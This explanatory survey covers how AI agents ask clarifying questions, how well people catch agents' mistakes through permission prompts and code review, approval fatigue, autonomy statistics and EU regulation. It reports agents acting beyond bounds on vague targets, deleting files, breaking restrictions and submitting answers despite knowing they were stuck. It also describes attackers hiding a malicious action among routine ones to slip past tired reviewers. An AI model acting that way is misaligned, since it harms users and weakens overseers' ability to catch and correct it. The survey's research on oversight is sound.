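*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of timing by removing a detail from a task and supplying it partway through. The table gives the results on MCP-Atlas, a set of tool-use tasks that take 6 to 20 actions. A task counts as a success if at least one of three attempts worked. The goal is what the agent should produce, and the input is the file or data source it should use.

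| When the agent got the detail | Success, goal missing | Success, input missing |
|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

A missing goal affects nearly every step, whereas an agent can sometimes find the right data source by exploring. These samples are small, with 18 combinations of model and task for goals and 28 for inputs. Late answers were more useful on programming tasks, where supplying the goal 90% of the way through still raised success from 46% to 71%. But some of those tasks took a single action, so in those cases the answer was not really late.

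Models that could choose when to ask questions tended to ask late. Each model was tested in 100 sessions of simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, typically halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

An agent can also limit the harm a wrong guess would do. When LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the user to finish. A coding agent that doesn't know how the user wants numbers rounded could put all its rounding in one function, so that a different answer would change only one line, and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer.

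### Whether models notice what is missing

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five details in each of 300 programming and database tasks. Most of the gaps became apparent only as the agent worked. One database task was to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". The agent could question a simulated person and received the missing detail if the question was relevant.

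With full information, four leading models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks and 67% to 85% of the programming tasks. When they had to ask for missing details, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 39% of the database tasks and 9% of the programming tasks. In the database tasks, it asked for 61% of the missing details, while GPT-5.4 asked for about 23%. The GPT models seldom detected that anything was missing. Claude sometimes stated in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway.

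The problem is somewhat smaller than the fall in success suggests, because an agent failed the whole task if it missed one detail, and the researchers kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking. Ordinary requests often have gaps that an agent can fill correctly by itself.

Newer models still ask rarely, and many of their questions are unnecessary. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer's screen for users who left out some of their requirements. On information-finding tasks, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a question in more than 5% of cases. Of the 609 questions asked across all models and tasks, 24% were about a requirement the user had omitted, 53% were about one the user had already stated, and the rest were unrelated to any requirement.

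Agents also seem to pay little attention to how much harm a mistake could do. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave agents 69 kinds of maintenance job, such as deleting old branches, with permission prompts turned off. When the request named the exact target, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were correct and stayed within bounds. When the target was vague, such as "the old one", the share fell to 8.6%.

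The agents asked more often as the target became vaguer. But they acted about as often when the request involved a shared or live system, where a mistake would do more harm (64.0% of runs), as when it didn't (65.5%). In the rule's terms, they responded to q but hardly at all to W. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives the agent something specific to ask, such as which branch the user means, while a warning of danger doesn't.

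Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, found a similar weakness with restrictions. They ran five models in four harnesses on 48 tasks, leaving the goal, the context or a restriction unclear. When a restriction was missing, agents completed 77.5% of the tasks, about as many as with full instructions, but broke the restriction every time they completed one. That result is partly unfair, because an agent that hasn't been told about a restriction may have no reason to ask about it. When the request mentioned the restriction ambiguously, agents had a clue but succeeded in only 33.7% of runs. The researchers estimate that answering the agents' questions would have raised this by only three percentage points.

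By the same estimate, answers would have raised success on tasks with a missing goal from 12.5% to 36.6%. Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment. The estimate replaces each run that asked a question with the same agent's results on the complete version of the task, so it assumes perfect answers.

The harness affects how often agents ask. In *AM-Bench*, the average rate was between 8.5% and 10.7% in three harnesses and 26.6% in the fourth. Ji and colleagues report that the model Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex but only 10.5% in another harness, OpenCode. They suspect that the difference comes from having a dedicated tool for asking the user, as Claude Code does.

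Agents can do much better when users answer their questions. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, removed details from tasks in several benchmarks and let agents question a simulated user. On MCP-Atlas, being able to ask raised the success rates of five models by 21 to 32 points, although most remained well below their scores on the complete tasks. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of its attempts, and a judging model found excessive questions in 38% of those attempts. Extra questions take up the user's time, and *Asking What Matters* (2026) finds that they can also fill the context with irrelevant material, which offsets the benefit of what the agent learns.

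Models can adjust how often they ask questions when told how busy the user is. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting with it, waiting to answer, or that the user was very busy. Across 300 attempts, it asked the waiting user 266 questions and the busy user 124. The answers improved its progress on the tasks by 25.6 points with the waiting user and 16.7 with the busy one, so it got about two-thirds of the benefit from less than half as many questions.

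### Why models guess or ask too much

Training a model only to finish tasks encourages it to guess rather than ask. Suppose the model gets a reward of 1 for passing the tests and 0 otherwise, and nobody is available to answer questions during training. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right gets 0.1 on average, while stopping to ask gets 0, so training makes guessing more likely. Trinh and colleagues point out that most agent benchmarks also reward guessing, because a lucky guess scores as well as an answer the agent has confirmed.

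Training for caution can have the opposite effect. If wrong actions lower the reward but questions don't, then c is zero, and the model gains by asking whenever it has any doubt. It may then ask about things it could look up or the user has already told it. These explanations are plausible but uncertain, because most of the studies tested finished models and did not compare ways of training them.

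Changing the prompt affects how readily agents ask questions without improving their judgement about when to ask. In *Ambig-DS* (2026), which tested agents on data-science tasks, a prompt that encouraged questions led agents to ask about clear tasks as well as ambiguous ones. A prompt that discouraged questions often led them to pick an interpretation without telling the user. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) report that models prompted to seek clarification either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

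Training a model to decide when to ask works better. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B by adding 0.3 to its reward for each relevant question and subtracting 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, they also added the share of missing details it had found. The model asked better questions and solved more unseen tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with programming, and training on programming helped with database tasks, which suggests that the model learned something general about detecting gaps. The test used only 30 unseen tasks of each type.

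Under that reward, asking a question pays off on average if the question has more than a 25% chance of being relevant, because a question with probability r of being relevant earns an expected 0.3r − 0.1(1 − r). This threshold doesn't depend on the user's time or on how much work would have to be redone. The model therefore learns to find gaps but gets no practice in judging which ones are worth an interruption.

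Other training methods also look promising. The trained agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question in response to 85.6% of vague instructions. Across vague and clear instructions together, its decision whether to ask was correct roughly 84% of the time. Li and colleagues reward a question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, and use a separate reward to teach the model when to ask.

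### Planning together in Magentic-UI

Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), supports all of these exchanges. A lead agent assigns work to other agents that browse the web, write code and handle files. The lead agent can also assign a step to the user.

If a request is unclear, the lead agent first asks the user about it. It then shows her a plan as a list of steps in plain language. She can edit the steps, type a request for changes or accept the plan. The agents do not start until she accepts. If the lead agent later decides the plan no longer works, it writes a new one and asks her to approve it.

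A plan cannot settle everything in advance. In one HiL-Bench experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the missing details in database tasks when it could explore the databases, but only 11% when it could ask questions without looking at them. The developer might approve a sensible plan for the price conversion and still need to answer a question when the agent discovers the half-cent problem.

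Mozannar and colleagues tested how a user's help affects agents' performance on 162 research questions from GAIA. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, and a language model played the user. In one version, the simulated user ran on o4-mini, a stronger model. In the other, it also ran on GPT-4o but had notes on each question, including a plan written by a person.

| Setting | Correct answers | Questions on which the agents asked for help |
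|---|---|---|
| No user | 30.3% | None |
| Simulated user with a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| Simulated user with notes | 51.9% | 10% |

Asking for help can't account for the whole 21.6-point improvement with the user who had notes, because it would have added only 10 points even if every request had turned a failure into a success. The simulated user also gave feedback on every plan, and it supplied the final answer for 18% of the questions because the agents had produced none.

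Mozannar and colleagues consider these results a lower bound on the value of human help, because a real user can step in at any time. But the simulated user was always available and attentive, and one version had a correct plan to work from, so a busy person without such a plan might help less.

The system rarely asked for help, partly because the lead agent's instructions tell it to try the other agents before asking the user. The researchers settled on this wording by using the system informally, since they had no data on when it should interrupt the user.

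In a user study, 12 people used Magentic-UI for an hour, running three tasks at once, such as ordering a pizza and comparing ticket prices for an aquarium. Many edited the plans to add their own preferences. Five wanted more clarifying questions when a task was vague, and two preferred to get several questions in one interruption, which would make each question less disruptive. Only 41.7% agreed that they would like to use the system frequently, and slowness was the main complaint. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether planning with the agent improved the results.

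### Changing the request midway

A user may also change her mind after the work has started. Zou, Miao and colleagues studied this in *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), using 165 tasks on working copies of websites. A simulated user interrupted the agent 60% of the way through a task to add a requirement, correct a mistake or withdraw a condition.

These changes affect earlier work differently. If the developer adds that gift cards need converting too, the agent can keep what it has done and extend it. If she corrects the rounding rule, the agent has to find everything that used the old rule, including tests that check for the old totals. If she withdraws a condition, such as a ban on changing the database, finished work may still be valid, but the agent should reconsider options it had ruled out.

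After users added a requirement, the six models met the full request in about 22% to 55% of tasks, with Claude Opus 4.5 doing best. It would have met the full request in only 13% of tasks without the new information, so it did use the update. Most of the successes came within about ten actions after the interruption. Zou and colleagues did not compare these results with runs in which the models had the whole request from the start, so the figures do not measure how much harm the interruption did.

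Among the three Claude models, the stronger ones wrote less extra text when requirements were added. Opus 4.5 wrote about 8% more, compared with 22% for Sonnet 4.5 and 44% for Haiku 4.5. The pattern did not hold across companies, since Mistral Large 3 had the lowest success rate of the six models but wrote only about 3% more. All six wrote more on the tasks that they failed both with and without the update.

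Some people who tried Magentic-UI found it hard to redirect. One complained that the agent "had a set idea" and did not adjust when the participant added an option. Four wanted to change an earlier step and rerun the task from there. Saved copies would make this possible for local files, but not for an order the agent had already placed.

### Taking over and handing back

Sometimes a user finds it easier to do a step herself than to explain it. Magentic-UI shows the agent's web browser inside the Magentic-UI window. If the user starts clicking in the browser, the agent pauses and she gets control immediately. She might choose a different seat on a shuttle bus, enter her payment details or complete a CAPTCHA. The interface reminds her to tell the agent what she changed before the agent resumes.

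The agent needs that message because its history still describes the page as it was before she took over. It should take a new screenshot before clicking anything, since a button may have moved. It should also keep the seat she chose. Otherwise, it might compare the page with its old plan, conclude that the seat is wrong and change it back.

Files pose the same problem. If the developer pauses the agent and corrects the rounding in an invoice template herself, the agent's history still contains the old template. Unless the agent reopens the file before its next edit, it may overwrite her correction. A short note explaining the change would help more than the corrected file alone, because the agent could then apply the same rounding rule to the other templates.

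Users also have to catch up when they return to an agent that has been working alone. Some participants in the Magentic-UI study found the system's summaries sufficient. One participant said it was difficult to work out what the agent had done if they didn't check a task straight away.

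## How well people catch an agent's mistakes

Permission prompts, plan approvals and final reviews protect the user only if she notices the agent's mistakes. In three experiments from 2026, the share of mistakes people caught ranged from about one in seven to three in five. People did best with a few prompts in plain language and worst when one dangerous command appeared among many routine ones.

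### One dangerous command in a permission prompt

Anthropic ran the largest test before making auto mode the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured.

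The testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Given the same commands, auto mode's reviewing model blocked 937, or 89.0%. The model blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people refused only six that the model had allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Model blocked | Model allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
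| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A harness that stopped a command whenever the person or the model flagged it would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Adding a person to the model would have raised detection by only about 0.6 percentage points. If people's misses had been unrelated to the model's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands the model missed. They refused six, which suggests that those commands were also harder for people to recognise.

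It also matters who has the final say. If the model only flagged commands and a person then decided whether to run them, the harness would have stopped only the 137 commands (13%) that both the model and the person caught, assuming people behaved as they did in this test.

People's detection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the model's stayed the same. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been those who clicked through fastest.

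The setting probably made people less careful than at work. The testers had no code of their own at risk, and a destructive command may seem harmless in an environment built for a study. The test also did not measure how often people refuse safe commands. Anthropic sells the product and used the result to justify changing it. These limits are unlikely to account for the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%, but they make 13.6% a poor estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands in their own projects.

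In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most commands are safe, so a careful reader would approve most of them too. A rejected plan may not contain a mistake, since the developer might just want the work done in a different order. Still, the difference suggests that people think harder about a plan, which describes the whole job in plain language, than about one shell command among many.

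### Plain language and fewer prompts

People did much better in the experiment in Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, which also produced the earlier result about rules that users write themselves. The 113 participants were Americans who did not work in software. Their simulated day had 18 agent actions, such as booking a ride to the airport, and seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

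Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. They had several advantages over Anthropic's testers. The prompts described each action in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third of the actions were ones they should refuse. Participants spent about eight seconds on each prompt.

Their decisions varied a lot with the action. Only 21% approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling, but 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight. Some of them may have been glad of the call, so the 59.6% reflects what people were willing to accept as well as what they noticed.

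In another group, a model let eight actions through and asked people about the other ten, including all seven that went too far. People had the final say, and they approved those seven 46% of the time. Cutting the prompts from 18 to ten did not make people stricter, although 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. Participants in every group reported feeling highly in control.

### Defects that pass the tests

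When a person reviews finished work, by contrast, a defect may leave no visible sign. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, a defect made the supplied tests fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements without failing the tests. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

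Participants readily identified the visible failures, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of three tasks, average confidence was only slightly lower after a miss (4.12) than after a success (4.30), so a reviewer's confidence is weak evidence that the work is right.

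One task was to total a member's charges. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got with each silent defect:

| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
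| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more defects by other routes, bringing the total to 28. Nearly everyone checked something, but choosing what to check was where they most often went wrong. In 23 tasks, they ran a generic check, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five others, they produced output that exposed the defect but did not recognise what it meant. Telling people to check more would therefore help less than showing them what the tests leave out.

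Better programmers caught more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but they may have spent some of the extra time repairing the defect.

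The checker formula from the discussion of feedback can estimate how much a review like this helps. These participants let through 61% of the silent defects, so f is 0.61. If an agent gets 80% of its tasks right and the reviewer accepts all the correct work, 87% of the work she accepts will be right. That is an improvement, but about one accepted piece in eight would still contain a defect.

The 39% average depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted, since the success rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The tasks were also short exercises with nothing at stake, and one participant said they felt unimportant and did not seem to deserve much effort.

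### Careful with the code, less careful with the commands

A developer who reads every line of code an agent writes can still miss other things the agent did. If the agent opened a file of passwords or sent data to another company's server while working, the finished code may not show it.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents produced. Of these careful reviewers, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant.

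The share of developers who often approved an action without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and they did not report using other safeguards more than other developers did.

Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. This does not show that learning about incidents makes people careless, because something the survey did not measure may explain both. The developers also reported their own habits, and people may overstate how carefully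 they work.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in each file, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands. Most permission prompts don't give the reader anything as specific to check. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in deployed products show a raw command on a single line, with more informative displays for file edits and plans.

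A short command can run a lot of code that the user doesn't see. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. In another case, Codex asked to run a dense script of several commands to replace one word in a file.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. The reports include 158 cases of actual harm, such as deleted projects, along with demonstrated attacks and weaknesses that had not yet hurt anyone. Problems with user review were a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had let the agent run without asking for approval, and in 31, the approval prompt did not tell the user enough to make an informed decision; some reports involved both.

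The model's own errors contributed to 168 reports and weaknesses in the harness to 218, so inattentive users were far from the only cause. The collection also leaves out cases in which a user read a prompt and prevented the damage, since few people would report that. The reports can therefore show how review fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it fails.

Many users in these reports noticed the harm too late to undo it. In reports that made clear when the user noticed, 83% noticed straight away, but 40% of the harm with a known outcome could not be reversed.

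### Why people miss mistakes

People had trouble supervising machines long before language models. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people to step in when the machine fails but deprives them of the practice they need to do it. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. If an agent writes all the shop's pricing code for a year, the developer will know that code less well when she has to judge a change to it.

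The programming experiment is consistent with this account, since people with stronger skills caught more defects. But it compared different people at one time, so it cannot show that using agents weakened anyone's skills. Mitchell and colleagues draw on studies of other kinds of AI use and on developers' own reports, and there is still little evidence about agents in particular.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. In the programming experiment, passing tests encouraged this. One participant said that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct", although the instructions had warned against this assumption. People are also more likely to agree with a proposal if they see it before forming their own view, and an agent nearly always proposes first.

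Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from answering many permission prompts. Some people respond by turning the prompts off. In Anthropic's data, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts disabled, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. If a harness turns them into a permanent rule, that rule may reflect only the user's fatigue.

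Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, treats attention as a limited budget that each prompt uses up. In his simulation, a person who has already reviewed ℓ prompts catches a dangerous action with probability

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the number of prompts the reviewer can check before her attention starts to fall. If C is 25, she catches every dangerous action in the first 25 prompts. Her catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each further prompt until it reaches 20%.

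Take the earlier price conversion with 200 actions, ten of them dangerous, but suppose the harness misses some of the dangerous ones when it asks less often. If those it does ask about are spread evenly among the prompts, the formula gives these results:

| Prompts | Dangerous actions among them | Dangerous actions she catches |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 3.8 |
| 40 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 4 | 4.0 |

Asking about 40 actions works best here, even though the harness lets one dangerous action through without a prompt. Turan's own simulation used 125 deliberately difficult actions and a C of 25. The fewest dangerous actions got through (42%) when the harness asked about 64% of the actions. When it asked about all of them, 57% of the dangerous actions got through.

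An attacker could also exploit a tired reviewer by hiding a malicious action among harmless ones. In a simulation with 50 harmless actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time when the harness sent the reviewer 88% of routine actions to check, and never when it sent 26%.

These results depend on a fatigue curve that Turan assumed and did not measure. Its least realistic assumption is that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions. Fatigue made their detection rate worse, but most of the misses must have had other causes, such as prompts that were hard to read or testers who had little reason to care. Reducing the number of prompts is therefore unlikely to be enough unless the remaining ones are also easier to understand.

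### Designing around the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should treat the needs of the person supervising an agent as just as important as the agent's capability. They suggest, for example, having the user write down what she expects before she sees the agent's proposal, so that the proposal does not shape her view. She could review related actions in one batch, and software could check anything that does not require judgement. An organisation could also ensure that the reviewer does not personally benefit from approving the work.

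Like Hsu and colleagues, they recommend planting known errors to test reviewers. The programming experiment gives this some support. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they recognised defects more often. Practice may explain part of the gain, and at least one participant began to suspect a trap.

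The effect of seeing an error may wear off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so the result is tentative. If it holds, an organisation would have to plant errors often to keep reviewers alert, which would take more of their time.

The full set of proposals is untested, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge drawbacks. Recording how long reviewers take and how often they object is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could use the records to judge employees. People may also dislike systems that make them think harder.

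Another approach is to show people what a command did instead of asking them to predict it. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes to files until the user accepts them. It asks for permission only when a command tries to reach a protected file, and the prompt names the file. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, and in the other three the changes stayed on hold for the user to review. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions.

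For the price conversion, the developer would review one list of changed files instead of dozens of commands. She could still overlook a wrong change in the list, and the experiment did not measure how well people review such lists. Like Claude Code's saved copies, the method can't undo changes to remote systems.

Weak supervision may also affect later models if companies train them on users' approvals. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this could become a cycle, though they do not show that it has happened. A tired reviewer is more likely to accept a confident, fluent explanation, so training on her approvals would teach the model to write more such explanations. The next reviewer would find the work easier to skim and harder to question. A company could reduce the risk by comparing approvals with a separate check of the work before training on them.

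### Whether the law should require approval

Anthropic opposes rules that would require people to approve every action, arguing that they would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. Its own test supports this for routine commands, where human review added very little to the model's review. The company also has a commercial interest in agents that work for longer without stopping.

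The test is weaker evidence about rare, high-stakes decisions, which Anthropic still advises people to review themselves. People might pay far more attention to a single prompt about the shop's live database than to one of many routine prompts, but the test did not measure this.

Mitchell and colleagues want to reserve people's attention for decisions that need human judgement and to require explicit checks before consequential steps. Like Anthropic, they do not call for people to approve every action. They differ from Anthropic mainly on how to deal with poor supervision. Anthropic has moved most routine decisions to a model, while they want companies to improve the conditions in which people supervise. The 2026 Singapore Consensus allows both approaches, since it ties human checkpoints to an action's risk and reversibility and accepts help from other AI systems.

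One argument for mandatory approval is that it makes somebody responsible for each action. But Dissanayake and colleagues caution that a final approval step can leave people formally responsible for work they don't understand well enough to judge. A developer who clicks "approve" on an unreadable script would be blamed for any damage it caused, despite having had little chance to prevent it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, but it does not require a person to approve every action. The people in charge must be able to monitor the system for anomalies, interpret its output, override or reverse its decisions and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. High-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring, but the article would not normally cover an agent that edits a shop's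 code.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems in 2026, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval in June. According to Mills' *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026), the rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Other high-risk systems, mainly those built into regulated products, have until August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October, also gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect.

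Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules list what overseers must be able to do, with little on whether people realistically can. The requirement about automation bias is an example. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who knew about security incidents were more likely to approve actions without close review, so a warning about automation bias may not help much unless the system also makes mistakes easier to see.

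## How much independence agents get in use, and what human help adds

An agent's design sets when it must stop for a person, but its users decide how much work to give it and how closely to watch it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) measured this using two data sources. The first was Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions, although nearly all the work is programming. The second was a sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' own agents made through Anthropic's public programming interface (API). The sample covers thousands of customers and many kinds of work, but Anthropic could not reliably link calls into sessions, so it had to examine each call separately.

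### How long agents run alone

The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. Only the longest turns grew much longer. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

The growth was steady, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic therefore thinks better models were only part of the cause, along with growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements. The longest turns shortened somewhat after mid-January, as the number of users doubled and people returned to work from the holidays.

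Turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy. Using a faster model or running subagents in parallel shortens the turn for the same job without giving the user more control.

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It compares the longest turns, which it puts at about 42 minutes here, with METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but acknowledges that the two are not directly comparable. It also cites its own staff's use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Anthropic released stronger models during those months, so the staff may have given agents more freedom because the agents had become more capable.

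### Why approvals and interruptions can both rise

People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions, so they may not be paying less attention.

Automatic approvals and interruptions can both become more common because a developer who lets the agent run can no longer stop a bad command by refusing to approve it, and has to interrupt the agent instead. Anthropic interprets the pattern as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

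That shift is probably not the whole explanation. Suppose experience changed only how often people chose automatic approval. Let m be the share of turns they interrupt with manual approval and a the share with automatic approval. If both kinds of session have the same number of turns, then

0.8m + 0.2a = 5%

0.6m + 0.4a = 9%

The solution is m = 1% and a = 21%, which would mean people interrupt 21 times as often with automatic approval. A difference that large seems unlikely. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks or have learned to recognise when an agent is going wrong.

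Claude Code also stops by itself to consult the user. It asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupt it. Anthropic had Claude classify samples of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. The most common reasons were:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the person interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
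| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The person had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | The person wanted to do the next step | 7% |
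| To get approval or confirmation | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only about a third of interruptions supply context or corrections. If the same is true of experienced users, they interrupt for this purpose in about 3% of turns. The data do not show how many mistakes users miss, or whether the agent asks at the right moments, which it often failed to do in the benchmarks described earlier.

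### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's follow-up in June, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), looked at who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed them to the person or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. In the price conversion, the developer would decide that the shop should store cents, and the agent would choose which files to edit.

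The agent took about ten actions per user message on average. The average was about eight when the user made most of the execution decisions, and about 16 when the agent made most of the planning decisions.

These studies cover a period when Claude Code asked for approval by default, so turning the prompts off was a choice that could indicate trust. Auto mode became the default in August, and the share of sessions without manual approval is now a weaker sign of what users prefer.

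Many users had already reduced the number of approval prompts in other ways. Anthropic reports that in June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without approval. For 43%, that included a very broad rule, such as one for all Python commands. So even in a session with manual approval turned on, few of the agent's actions might need it.

### Evidence from other agents

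*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's data to study Codex, counting each agent's running time separately. On 11 June, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex had 2.5 hours of agent work. Employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours a day, which is possible only with several agents running at once.

In the week before, 28.6% of Codex users at OpenAI ran five or more agents at the same time at least once. Outside the company, about two-thirds of users never ran more than one at a time. OpenAI's staff know the tools unusually well and have no usage limits, so they are a poor guide to typical workplaces. Running several agents at once also makes close supervision difficult, because someone who runs five for an hour can give each an average of at most 12 minutes of attention.

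Businesses that build their own agents often give them less independence. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and analysed survey responses about 86 agents in full or trial use. About 68% of the agents ran for ten steps or fewer before a person stepped in, and 47% ran for fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 teams had set the sequence of steps in advance, so many of these systems are closer to workflows than to agents, as defined earlier.

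The teams limited autonomy mainly to make their systems reliable. One agent diagnoses faults in live software and recommends a fix, but an engineer has to carry it out. The only team that let its agent explore freely did so inside a sandbox and tested the results automatically. The survey closed in October 2025 and drew heavily on the researchers' professional networks, so its percentages may not describe current agents or typical companies.

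Public templates suggest much less human control. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) examined 6,003 templates for n8n, a service that lets people connect language models to email, databases and other programs without writing much code. The study traced the paths from each model's output to any action in an outside service.

| What stands between the model and an outside action | Share of templates |
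|---|---|
| Explicit human approval | 2.78% |
| Software checks or other program logic | 41.80% |
| Nothing detected | 26.52% |
| The template has no such action | 22.71% |
| The researchers could not trace the path | 6.20% |

One of the few templates with human approval sends a draft to a reviewer by Slack or email. If the reviewer approves, the software publishes it. If nobody answers in time, the software sends the request to a manager instead of publishing the draft.

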